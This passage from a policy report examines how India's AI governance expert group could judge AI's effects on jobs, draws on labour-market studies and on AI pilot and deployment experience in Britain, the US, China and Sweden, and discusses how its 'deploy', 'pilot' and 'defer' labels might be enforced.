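The labour test sets India's method apart from the EU's risk tiers and the Reserve Bank's guidance. It is also the hardest of MeitY's four tests to apply, because officials can only predict what will happen to a hospital's technicians, while they can check whether it has digital X-rays.

Economists still disagree about what AI has already done to jobs in the United States, where the data are much better than in India. The AIGEG therefore probably cannot predict how many jobs a particular use will remove. It could more realistically find out how many people do the work now, where they live and what other work they could get.

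### The Economic Survey's own estimate

Nageswaran's office produced its own estimate for the Economic Survey 2025-26, but used American data. It reasoned that white-collar services in the United States are furthest along in adopting AI, and that India's may follow a similar path later. As The Federal noted, the Survey does not assess AI's actual effect on Indian jobs.

The economists studied monthly employment of non-supervisory staff in professional, business and information services, which include consultancies and software companies, from March 2016 to July 2025. Their autoregressive distributed lag model estimates how employment depends on its own recent past and on wages, national output, consumer prices and interest rates. They added a term that marks the months after December 2022, when generative AI tools were spreading, and another that allows the link between output and employment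 to change from that date.

The main result is a long-run estimate of -0.938 for that change in the link, with a standard error of 0.154. The minus sign means that employment in these industries rose less for a given increase in output than before. The estimate is about six times its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The Survey does not state the units. If employment and output are both in logarithms, as the size of the numbers suggests, a 1% rise in output raised employment by about 0.94 percentage points less than it used to. That would be a large change, although the Survey says the labour intensity of output has declined only "marginally".

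The economists ran the same model on the rest of the private sector and got -0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something evidently changed in business and information services but not elsewhere.

This does not show that AI was the cause, because the model contains a date but no measure of AI use. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back at about the same time. The model includes interest rates, which had also risen sharply, but it would miss a change in how strongly these industries respond to them. The comparison with other industries helps rule out causes that affected the whole economy equally, but not causes that mainly affected software and consulting. Nageswaran's office says it tested for structural change and not for the effects of AI.

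The model also gives a positive coefficient, 9.409, for the period after December 2022, and the Survey suggests that firms may have been taking on staff to integrate new systems. That reading is doubtful because, in a model of this kind, the coefficient alone applies only when output is zero on the model's scale. At any realistic level of output, the negative term offsets some or all of it, so the coefficient is not evidence that firms hired more people.

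Even if this estimate were perfect, it would be little help in labelling a use, because it averages the effects of every AI tool across several industries and shows a change only after it has happened.

### Young workers in the United States

The Survey also offers some reassurance from published research. It cites work by three Stanford economists as showing a "minor" difference in job prospects between occupations with high and low exposure to AI. "Exposure" here means how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

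"Minor" fairly describes the effect on experienced workers, but not on the youngest. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and adjusted for changes that affected each employer as a whole. That November, two months before the Survey came out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16%. By then, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

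The error matters in India, given Nageswaran's own warning about the loss of entry-level work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a further revision in August 2026. They now emphasise a simpler measure, which makes no adjustment for employers:

| Data up to | Shortfall, adjusted for employers | Shortfall, simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Not given |
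| June 2026 | Not the headline measure | 19% |

The 19% comes from comparing two groups of 22- to 25-year-olds since November 2022. Employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If employment in the more exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 110% of its starting level. It was instead at 89%, which is about 19% lower (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

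There was still no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Most of the gap for young workers came from companies hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals. Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people, and 30% of them leave each year. If it installs a voice agent and stops hiring, it will have 700 employees after one year and 490 after two without dismissing anyone. But the 600 people it would normally have hired in those two years will have to look for work elsewhere. An assessment that counts only redundancies would miss this effect, so the AIGEG would also need to count vacancies that never appear.

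### Whether AI is the cause

Fortune (2026) reported that critics have offered other explanations for the American figures, including interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who do not claim that AI caused the gap, found that it persisted when they excluded technology companies and controlled for remote work and exposure to interest-rate increases. The gap shrank when they controlled for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

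Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a stronger reason for caution. They found in US government data that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to generative AI recently fell by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008-09 recession and its aftermath, long before generative AI existed.

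In the earlier recessions, the exposed industries cut jobs for both age groups, but in the recent episode employment of older workers appears to have held up. This difference is consistent with the idea that AI replaces junior workers and helps experienced staff, but does not prove it. Meng and Chen also found that results from a second government source depended heavily on the method, with one calculation giving a relative decline of about 12% and another only 2%.

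Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on overall employment. It also describes a British study in which companies highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff.

The American finding most useful to the AIGEG may be that employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complemented workers. MeitY's roadmap task also distinguishes automation from augmentation. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make this distinction only because they had records of how people were already using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Before deployment, the AIGEG would have only the supplier's description of how customers will use a product, and each customer might use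 it differently.

### Evidence from India

Indian data so far show little sign that occupations exposed to AI are shrinking. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) combines the government's Periodic Labour Force Survey with several measures of AI exposure. Between 2018 and 2025, India added about 2.4 million software, database and network professionals and 2.7 million business, finance and sales professionals. The number of keyboard operators, who include typists and data-entry clerks, rose by 740,000.

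These totals cover seven years, more than half of them before ChatGPT, so rapid hiring in the early years could hide a later slowdown. Even so, the contrast with young American workers is a warning against deciding labels by exposure scores. Both studies used one of the same sets of scores, but the outcomes looked very different. A high score means that AI could do or assist with much of the work, but the AIGEG cannot tell from it whether employers will cut jobs or expand.

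World Bank figures suggest that AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in India than in richer countries. The bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The technology could make workers noticeably more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the bank, put the share at risk in India at slightly above 4% (*Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption*, Times of Oman, 2026).

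Figures from Ahmed and colleagues imply that India has about 490 million workers aged 15 to 59, so 4% is roughly 20 million people. Replacing that many jobs would take about two and a half years at the rate of non-farm job creation India needs. The World Bank's estimate doesn't cover when these jobs might be lost or which products would replace them.

Other measures give much larger numbers. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* classifies about 22% of South Asian jobs as exposed, but that includes many workers who would use AI to do more. An official who treated all exposed jobs as at risk would overstate the danger about fivefold.

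In India, job losses from AI might come before the gains, a risk that the totals don't show. A joint study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, reported by Dawn, found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those it could help lack a reliable internet connection.

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), written with NASSCOM and the consultancy BCG, concentrates on technology services. It counts more than nine million technology and customer-service professionals in India and recommends a national mission to train people in AI. According to Greater Kashmir, it warns of significant job losses in technology services by 2031 but also says up to four million jobs could be created within five years. The outcome depends partly on what the government and companies do, so the roadmap is more useful as a plan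 than as a forecast of how any single AI use will affect jobs.

Some Indian economists think fears of job losses from AI are overdone. *AI and Jobs*, from the research institute ICRIER, argues that gloomy predictions can be self-fulfilling because they make employers cautious and young people pessimistic. The AIGEG should take this risk seriously if it publishes its assessments, since a poorly supported forecast of job losses could discourage people from training for jobs that would still have existed.

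### From tasks to jobs

In October 2026, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras published a white paper that shows why these predictions are so difficult. As reported in IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), the researchers distinguish four levels at which AI can have an effect: the task, the job, the occupation and the labour market. The call-centre agent illustrates them:

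1. **Task.** The agent can answer routine questions about a bill. A company can test this before deployment.
2. **Job.** Staff might handle only the difficult calls, or check the agent's answers. This depends on how the company reorganises the work.
3. **Occupation.** The number of call-centre workers in India depends on how many companies do the same, and on whether cheaper service leads customers to call more.
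4. **Labour market.** The effect on former staff depends on which other employers are hiring nearby.

Each step requires more assumptions than the last. MeitY's labour test is about the fourth level, but most of the evidence a supplier can offer is about the first.

The researchers sort Indian jobs into those where AI does most of the skilled work and a person mainly checks it, and those where the person remains in charge and uses AI as a tool. In their sample, which covered outsourcing, manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, finance, law and software, employers had redesigned every job instead of eliminating it. A redesigned job may still need fewer people, and the researchers describe their categories as hypotheses for further study.

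They also found that employers automate for different reasons. Automating to cut costs creates a need to support displaced workers, whereas using a machine to keep people out of a sewer makes the work safer. The AIGEG could ask for the reason before deployment, which would give it some indication of the likely effect on jobs. The white paper recommends continuing to encourage the spread of AI, while researching India's labour market and organising help for workers changing jobs.

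### What the data leave out

India has no equivalent of O*NET, the American database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, so researchers usually apply American descriptions to Indian jobs. But an American clerk may spend the day in one software system, while an Indian clerk with the same job title may also carry files between offices and deal with people at a counter. An AI exposure score based on the American job could be badly wrong for the Indian one.

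The Periodic Labour Force Survey also identifies occupations only in broad groups. ADP's records, by contrast, distinguish more than 7,000 job titles, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) uses them to update its figures on young workers every month. The Indian survey could show a decline in clerical work, but researchers would struggle to tell from it whether AI that handles insurance claims caused the decline.

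Changes in how officials classify jobs can alter job counts by as much as the effects the AIGEG wants to predict. Between 2018-19 and 2025, the number of self-employed managers in the survey fell by about 18 million. Ahmed and colleagues think many small shopkeepers and similar workers were probably moved to another category. The apparent loss is almost as large as the World Bank's estimate of 20 million Indian jobs at risk.

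Informal work is the most serious gap. About 35% of India's non-farm workers are self-employed, and most of them have no employees. AI may harm them without making them unemployed. If a self-employed designer loses half their orders to an AI image generator, they still count as employed. The loss would show up only in earnings, which the survey measures unreliably for the self-employed because it cannot separate pay for their labour from business profits.

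Unpaid helpers in a family business also count as employed. A call-centre worker who loses a salaried job and starts helping in a parent's shop would therefore leave total employment unchanged. The AIGEG would have to look at earnings, hours and type of work as well as the number of people employed.

Some of this information would be cheap to collect. Before a large deployment, a company could report how many employees and contractors do the work, where they are based, how many it hires each year and how many it expects to need afterwards. A survey of the surrounding area could then cover the drivers, canteen workers and cleaners who depend on the office but are not on its payroll. This information would show whether a mistake would affect 50 people in Mumbai or 5,000 in a small city with few other employers, though it would not predict the final effect on employment.

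### How long a judgement lasts

Even a good assessment could soon be out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

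MeitY created the AIGEG about eight months before December 2026. If the length of task that AI models can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 4.7-fold in eight months, for example from five hours in April to about 23 hours in December. Over a full year, it would grow about tenfold.

This does not mean that AI threatens 4.7 times as many jobs as it did in April. METR's tasks are largely in software, and a model that fails half the time is not ready to work unsupervised in most companies. Employers also need time to buy systems, reorganise work and satisfy their regulators. Task length hardly matters for a call centre, because a typical call takes minutes. Accuracy, price and command of Indian languages matter more.

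In software work, the label for an AI use could change as the AI takes on longer tasks. An assistant that wrote short pieces of code in April still needed an engineer to put them together. By December, its successor might complete a day's work for the engineer to review. The company could call both coding assistants, although the first mostly augments a junior engineer's work and the second might automate it. The IIT Madras researchers expect a similar shift, from AI that helps with single tasks to AI that carries out whole workflows.

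A label on software tools might therefore need review every few months, but one on reading X-rays in public hospitals could last longer because equipment and staffing change slowly. A review could also start automatically when a company lets AI finish work without a person checking it or stops recruiting for the job. Both changes are easier to observe than the general progress of AI and matter more to workers.

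### Who would do the assessing

The labour ministry has no seat on the AIGEG, which is a serious weakness in a group that has to judge whether workers can adjust. The ministry runs e-Shram, the national register of informal workers, and would have to help deal with the consequences of a wrong "deploy" label. MeitY would get much of the credit for rapid adoption but would have to deal with little of the fallout.

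The AIGEG should consider the labour ministry's advice and weigh it against that of other members, even though giving the ministry a seat would not produce the missing data and the ministry might be too ready to protect existing jobs at the expense of better ones. The AIGEG could get this advice without changing its membership by making the ministry's written opinion a standard part of every labour assessment.

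Among the existing members, the Chief Economic Adviser has a staff of economists, but the office's published work on AI and jobs deals with whole industries. NITI Aayog has studied technology jobs in more detail, but with the industry's own association. TPEC has no labour economist, but it could at least take a common set of questions from the white paper by IIT Madras, where Ravindran works.

Independent researchers could help check the results. The Institute for Human Flourishing, an India-based research organisation launched in September 2026, plans an "AI and Jobs Observatory" to follow workers' experiences, according to Business Standard's *India-based research policy lab launched at UNGA to promote pro-worker AI* (2026). MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, welcomed its plans to gather evidence on the informal economy. An observatory would mostly show what happened after deployment, but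 the AIGEG could use its findings to correct earlier labels.

Companies have the best information about the jobs they intend to change, but also the strongest reason to understate the losses. A sensible arrangement would have companies supply the headcounts, the labour ministry and the states judge what other work is available, and the Chief Economic Adviser's office add up the effects across industries. The AIGEG could set this up under its present mandate, which doesn't, however, give it the power to make companies supply the headcounts.

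## What pilots and deployment plans have achieved in other countries

A pilot can provide evidence that a forecast cannot. A government can, for example, install an AI tool in ten hospitals and see what happens. But a pilot helps only if someone measures the results and acts on them, which governments abroad have found much harder than starting pilots.

### Britain's "Scan, Pilot, Scale"

Britain adopted a method that resembles India's labels in January 2025. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He recommended that public bodies take up AI in three steps:

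1. **Scan.** Keep track of what AI can do and match it to the most important problems in public services. According to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*, this includes a team that follows technical developments for the whole government.
2. **Pilot.** Build a prototype or buy a system quickly, test it and publish the results.
3. **Scale.** Take the pilots that work and spread them beyond the organisations that ran them.

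The steps cover only the government's own use of AI and have no equivalent of "defer", whereas MeitY's labels could apply to any company.

Two months later, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, found a gap between the second step and the third. Its *Use of AI in Government* (2025) concluded that DSIT had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". It cited an earlier survey of 87 government bodies, in which 70% were piloting or planning to use AI but only 37% had deployed any. Without a shared record, one department could pay to repeat another's failed experiment. The committee told DSIT to collect and circulate the results of pilots, and to explain how it would identify products worth spreading.

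Some tools have spread since then. By January 2026, AI was assisting with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service (NHS), or 2.4 million scans, according to the government's progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). About 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities had access to Minute, which writes up meetings. These figures measure use, not how many patients got a correct diagnosis sooner.

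The government also launched a group of pilots called the AI Exemplars in May 2025. *Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars*, a timeline from the Government Digital Service (GDS), lists tools for planning decisions, tax compliance, probation casework and discharging hospital patients. A year later, GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) gave a fairly candid account of the results. Departments could find good uses and test them, and probation staff had used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings. But growth beyond the pilots was "slow and resource intensive". Teams struggled to prove a tool's value early on, buy it under government procurement rules and get their data ready. Several departments were also duplicating work, as the MPs had feared. GDS is now moving to a smaller number of large projects.

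Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that DSIT closed four pilots in the spring of 2026. One was Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy papers and prepare briefings. It was part of a set of tools launched only in January 2025. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said the pilots had succeeded but that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. A government that builds its own general-purpose assistant competes with technology companies that improve theirs every few months, so even a successful pilot can be closed.

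Murray promised to share what DSIT had learned from the closed pilots through its AI Knowledge Hub, an internal library of guidance and examples. That partly answers the MPs' complaint about lost lessons. But in May 2026 DSIT postponed its work on measuring the cost of outdated computer systems until the autumn, and its framework for buying AI until September, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Both directly affect whether a pilot can grow. A second committee of MPs found in June that the government still had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms, according to a summary of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

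### Why government pilots rarely grow

Britain's difficulties are common. The OECD cites a European Commission database of nearly 1,500 AI uses in the EU's public sector, of which 58% were still being planned, developed or piloted. A similar database for Latin America lists 70% of uses as in operation, but researchers built it from public information, which probably misses many small trials. The OECD expected more uses to have moved past testing by now, since most rely on established technology rather than the latest models. It also had trouble finding out how pilots ended, because governments seldom publish updates.

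The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reviewed 200 government uses of AI and found that agencies often adopted it piecemeal, with nobody responsible for drawing lessons across government.

Skills and data are among the most common obstacles, and both are on MeitY's list of readiness tests. But a pilot can pass these tests even if a national rollout would fail them. A pilot team can choose a well-run hospital, clean its records by hand and have the supplier's engineers on call, which can't be done for a thousand hospitals. Data may also exist but be unusable because agencies can't share them or need months of approvals to do so. The OECD found this problem at every level of government, which is a good reason for the AIGEG to interpret "data availability" strictly.

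Tax authorities told the OECD that small pilots are cheap and easy but that costs can grow very quickly as pilots are expanded. If an AI office assistant cost $30 per person per month, licences for a six-month pilot with 7,600 staff, the size of one that Australia ran, would cost about $1.4 million. Licences for 100,000 staff would cost $36 million a year, before any spending on training, security or connections to old software.

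Whether such a tool pays for itself is disputed. The Australian Treasury estimated that it would cover its licence fee if it freed a mid-level official for 13 minutes of more valuable work a week. But the *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from Britain's National Audit Office, warns that a few minutes saved across many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time. If a clerk drafts a letter faster but it still waits three days for a signature, the citizen gets it no sooner. The auditors found that promises of large financial savings from AI were "not yet borne out" in government or in business. A pilot should therefore count finished work, such as claims settled or patients treated, as well as minutes saved.

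Many pilots measure neither their benefits nor their costs. The OECD cites a British government review in which only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits and only 16% had forecast their costs. Without figures for benefits or costs, officials have little basis for deciding whether to expand or stop a pilot.

Pilots abroad also offer India little help with its labour test. The National Audit Office reported in 2024 that British departments were not yet considering in detail how AI would change the make-up of their workforces. Pilots are unlikely to show job losses anyway, because employers seldom reorganise a department around a tool they may switch off in six months.

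### The American inventory

The United States publishes a list of the government's AI uses that records the stage each has reached, and India has no such list. President Trump ordered agencies to compile it in 2020, and Congress later made it a legal requirement. It excludes the Department of Defense, parts of the intelligence services, and private companies.

The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines four stages for agencies to choose from. A use is in "pre-deployment" while an agency is developing or buying it, and a "pilot" when the agency has deployed it in a limited test. It is operational once it supports the agency's work, and "retired" once the agency has given it up. The latest inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. The counts below are from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), which rebuilt the official file.

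| Stage | Uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) puts one-year growth in reported US federal AI uses at 69%. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) puts it at 105%, starting from a lower total for 2024. Neither figure is a good measure of adoption. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425 mostly because it began to report research projects, a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

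The inventory also marks 445 uses as "high-impact", which broadly means that an agency relies on the AI as the main basis for a decision with serious consequences for people. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set the rules for these uses in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies must apply minimum safeguards and suspend any high-impact AI that performs badly. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system. The American government therefore sorts its own AI by both stage and potential harm, much as a combined system in India might.

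Agencies had until April 2026 to make these uses comply or stop them. Several changed their entries around that date. Some added details of their safeguards, while others removed the high-impact label, according to FedScoop. It is unclear how many systems agencies switched off because of the deadline, since the 314 retired uses may include systems retired for other reasons, such as cost.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders cannot check any that the agency has not described.

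Agencies also have some freedom to decide which rules apply to them. They judged 110 uses not to be high-impact even though the rules presume that they are. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, but it is often hard to know how much a person relied on a machine's advice. Brookings found 32 uses that counted as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. Some of these changes may be correct, since the definition had become narrower. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the wording confused some officials and could be a loophole for others.

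India could copy the inventory cheaply, starting with the ministries' own systems. Each use would need a permanent identity number so that the public could follow it from pilot to deployment or closure. Some American agencies still do not assign these numbers. The reclassified systems show why, if "defer" ever has real consequences, the AIGEG will need someone outside the sponsoring ministry to check how each use is described.

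### China's targets for speed

China's "AI Plus" plan is closer to MeitY's ten-year roadmap than anything in Britain or the United States, because it covers the whole economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025. It calls for AI to spread through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society.

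These are targets for how fast AI spreads. The State Council did not make them conditional on readiness or explain how officials should calculate the percentages, so a factory that uses one AI camera and one run largely by AI agents might both count. The plan also calls for officials to assess the risks that AI applications pose to jobs and to steer innovation towards uses that create work, but it sets no numerical target for employment.

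The nearest official measure of progress is the China Internet Network Information Center's count of people who use generative AI. It rose from 249 million in December 2024 to 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million, or about 43% of the population, in December 2025. Most of that growth came before the State Council issued its plan, so little of it can be due to the plan. The count also includes people who only use chatbots for everyday tasks, so it is a poor measure of how widely industry and government use AI.

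Targets like these come with deadlines, which MeitY's instructions lack, and a ministry with a deadline has to find the money and staff. But an official whose career depends on reaching 70% has good reason to count installations and little reason to report that a tool is useless. If the AIGEG wants targets in its roadmap, it would do better to set them for the conditions that let AI spread, such as the share of district hospitals with digital X-rays, or for results, such as how long patients wait for a diagnosis.

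### A trial that gave a clear answer

The best recent example of a conclusive test comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two nearly equal groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, AI first scored the images for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

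| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row is calculated from the other two, as in 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. The AI group had no more false alarms than the comparison group, and interim results had already shown 44% fewer readings for radiologists.

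The trial tested whether screening with AI was at least as safe as screening without it, and it was. It is not yet known whether using AI saves lives. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here because they include those the radiologists missed and tend to be aggressive. They were 12% less common with AI, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, though some of these may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

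The trial had to be so large because fewer than two women in every 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings. In a pilot with 5,000 women in each group, the same rates would produce about nine such cancers without AI and eight with it, too few to show whether the AI was safe.

The answer took almost five years because the researchers recruited women from April 2021 to December 2022 and then had to wait for the cancers that appeared before the next screening. By then, the software they had tested was several years old. Sweden got useful evidence sooner because the researchers published an interim safety check in 2023. A government could use an early result like that to extend a pilot to more hospitals while it waits for the final results.

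This trial is of limited use to an Indian district hospital. Sweden invites healthy women for regular mammograms, while India's public screening relies mainly on physical examination. A woman who has a mammogram in a district hospital is therefore more likely to have already found a lump, and software that is accurate for healthy women may perform differently for her. The hospital may also have older machines and younger patients, whose denser breast tissue is harder to read.

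Staffing differs even more. AI saved Swedish radiologists work largely by removing the second reading, which a hospital with one radiologist probably doesn't do. Where there is no radiologist, staff might rely on the AI alone, which the trial did not test. AI could well be more valuable there than in Sweden, because the alternative is a long wait or no expert opinion, but India would have to run its own trial to find out. It might get a first answer faster than Sweden did, because when a patient has a lump, doctors usually take a biopsy soon afterwards to confirm or rule out cancer.

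### When a pilot should become a deployment

Few AI uses need a trial of 106,000 people. A few weeks of testing in several offices may be enough for a tool that summarises meetings, because someone who was there can usually correct a mistake. The amount of evidence needed should depend on how serious a mistake would be, how hard it would be to notice and whether anyone could put it right.

The National Audit Office recommends that organisations know how they will decide to stop, expand or redesign a pilot, and how they will score its success. For India, that would mean settling the questions before the pilot begins. Here is how they might look for an AI tool that reads chest X-rays in district hospitals:

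| Question | Evidence that would support "deploy" |
|---|---|
| Does it beat current practice? | Patients with tuberculosis start treatment sooner than in similar hospitals without the tool, and doctors miss no more cases |
| Does it work in ordinary places? | Results hold up in hospitals with old machines, weak internet connections and few specialists |
| Can staff control it? | Staff catch most of the errors that testers deliberately insert |
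| Can the state afford it? | The budget covers training, repairs and support for every hospital, as well as licences |
| What happens to workers? | Hospitals report changes in staffing, hiring and duties, and have a plan for anyone whose job goes |

The comparison with similar hospitals matters most, because a new doctor or a quiet season might also shorten waiting times during a pilot. Choosing at random which hospitals get the tool first would largely solve this problem, and it takes little extra effort when the state cannot supply them all at once.

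An AI use that does well on these questions could still fail in hospitals unlike those in the pilot, so it should expand in stages, with the same measurements at each stage. It might then be classed as "deploy" for one state or one type of hospital before the whole country.

The auditors also warn about pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls". One remedy is a rule that the tool must go out of service when the pilot ends unless someone decides, on the evidence, to keep it. The hospital should be able to ask for a short extension if patients have come to depend on the tool. Officials should publish the results of failed pilots too, since another state may be about to try the same thing.

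GDS's most useful lesson for the AIGEG is probably that a central body helps most when it removes an obstacle many projects share. If the group agreed on one set of rules for sharing hospital data, or one standard contract for buying AI, every X-ray pilot in the country would have a better chance of growing.

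## What force the labels have and what India has done so far

A "defer" label would not oblige any private company to wait. MeitY gave the AIGEG its mandate through an Office Memorandum, citing no Act of Parliament and setting no penalties. It sent copies only to the group's members and to officials in the ministry. India's constitution protects the right to carry on a business, and the government generally needs a law to restrict that right. If the AIGEG deferred AI call-centre agents, an online shop could still install one without breaking the law.

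One of the AIGEG's tasks that directly concerns companies is to issue guidelines so that "firms are held accountable for compliance with local laws". The guidelines can explain how existing laws apply to AI, but they cannot impose new duties.

MeitY can bind companies when a statute gives it the power to. In February 2026, two months before it created the AIGEG, the government amended its rules for online platforms to cover realistic AI-generated content. The law firm AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) lists the resulting duties as in force. Platforms must label such content and take technical steps to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful material. They must also remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).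 When the government proposed further changes to the rules that spring, press bodies called for it to withdraw the draft, the IAPP reported. These rules apply to platforms, so MeitY could not use them to require an insurer to keep its claims clerks.

### What the government can withhold

The government can still make a deferred use harder to pursue by withholding things that companies want. Nageswaran's office called access the state's most effective lever and argued in the Economic Survey 2025-26 that using it would influence companies "without expanding the statutory footprint of regulation". Its proposal, however, was to reward companies for handling Indian data accountably and keeping some of the value in India. A label applies to a use, not a company, so a firm that handles data accountably could still have a product on "defer". To enforce its labels this way, the AIGEG would need the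 bodies that award grants and contracts to add a new condition.

The simplest first step would be to use grants: the government could require a "deploy" or "pilot" label before it funds a project. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, and the government already attaches conditions to some AI funding. In one programme for hospitals, a project receives no money until the hospital's ethics committee approves it, according to a statement to Parliament that Lokmat Times published.

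The influence this gives depends on how much money reaches companies, because a company that doubts a grant will arrive has little reason to change its plans to get one. ThePrint reported that MeitY asked for 282 billion rupees for 2026-27 and received 216 billion, about 17% less than the previous year's allocation. The IndiaAI Mission also spent little in its first two years.

The government also buys AI. In October 2026 Vaishnaw announced that it would draw up a panel of approved startups and other companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). The panel would vet companies rather than uses of AI, so an approved company could still win a contract for a use labelled "defer". Departments could close this gap by stating the AIGEG's label in every tender.

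The labels are harder to enforce through access to public data and computing power. AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing AI resources, held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. ICSI, the professional body for company secretaries, reported that IndiaAI has agreed to give the Indian Council of Medical Research subsidised access to processors.

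Withholding these resources could do the opposite of what the AIGEG wants. If it defers an X-ray tool because the developer has too few images of Indian patients, denying the developer public data would keep the tool on "defer" indefinitely. Withholding data would make more sense for a finished product that could displace many workers, but such a product needs the help least. A company ready to replace its call-centre staff already has recordings of its calls and can rent computing power commercially.

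A regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes some rules while a company tests a product on a limited number of customers, suits uses labelled "pilot" better than those labelled "defer". Officials told Aryan in April that they expected sandboxes to be part of the legal framework for AI. But companies have a reason to enter a sandbox only if a rule restricts what they want to do. A retailer that can already use a customer-service agent with all its customers has no reason to test it in a sandbox.

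Sector regulators have the most power to enforce the labels, because they can issue binding rules to the companies they supervise. The AIGEG can coordinate policy with them, but MeitY did not give it the power to instruct them. If the group deferred a use because banks had poor data or too few people able to supervise the system, the RBI could make the deferral binding, since both problems affect customers. A "defer" label meant to protect jobs would be harder to enforce, because the RBI would have to justify the rule under its own legal powers. Existing regulators are least able to enforce the labour test, which was the main reason for proposing the labels.

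The effect of a "defer" label would therefore depend heavily on who wanted to use the system:

| Organisation | What the government could do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Central ministry | Refuse the money or tell it to wait | Strong |
| State hospital | Withhold central grants | Depends on whether the state can pay for the system itself |
| Bank | Ask the RBI for a rule | Strong if the problem is data or skills, weak if it is jobs |
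| Startup with IndiaAI support | End its grant or cheap computing | Moderate, until it finds private investors |
| Retailer with its own money | Publish the label and try persuasion | Weak |

The AIGEG could persuade more effectively if it published its reasons. A published label would let a retailer's investors ask why the company was using a system that the government considered unready, and would let a customer who suffered a loss cite the label in court.

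### No labels by December 2026

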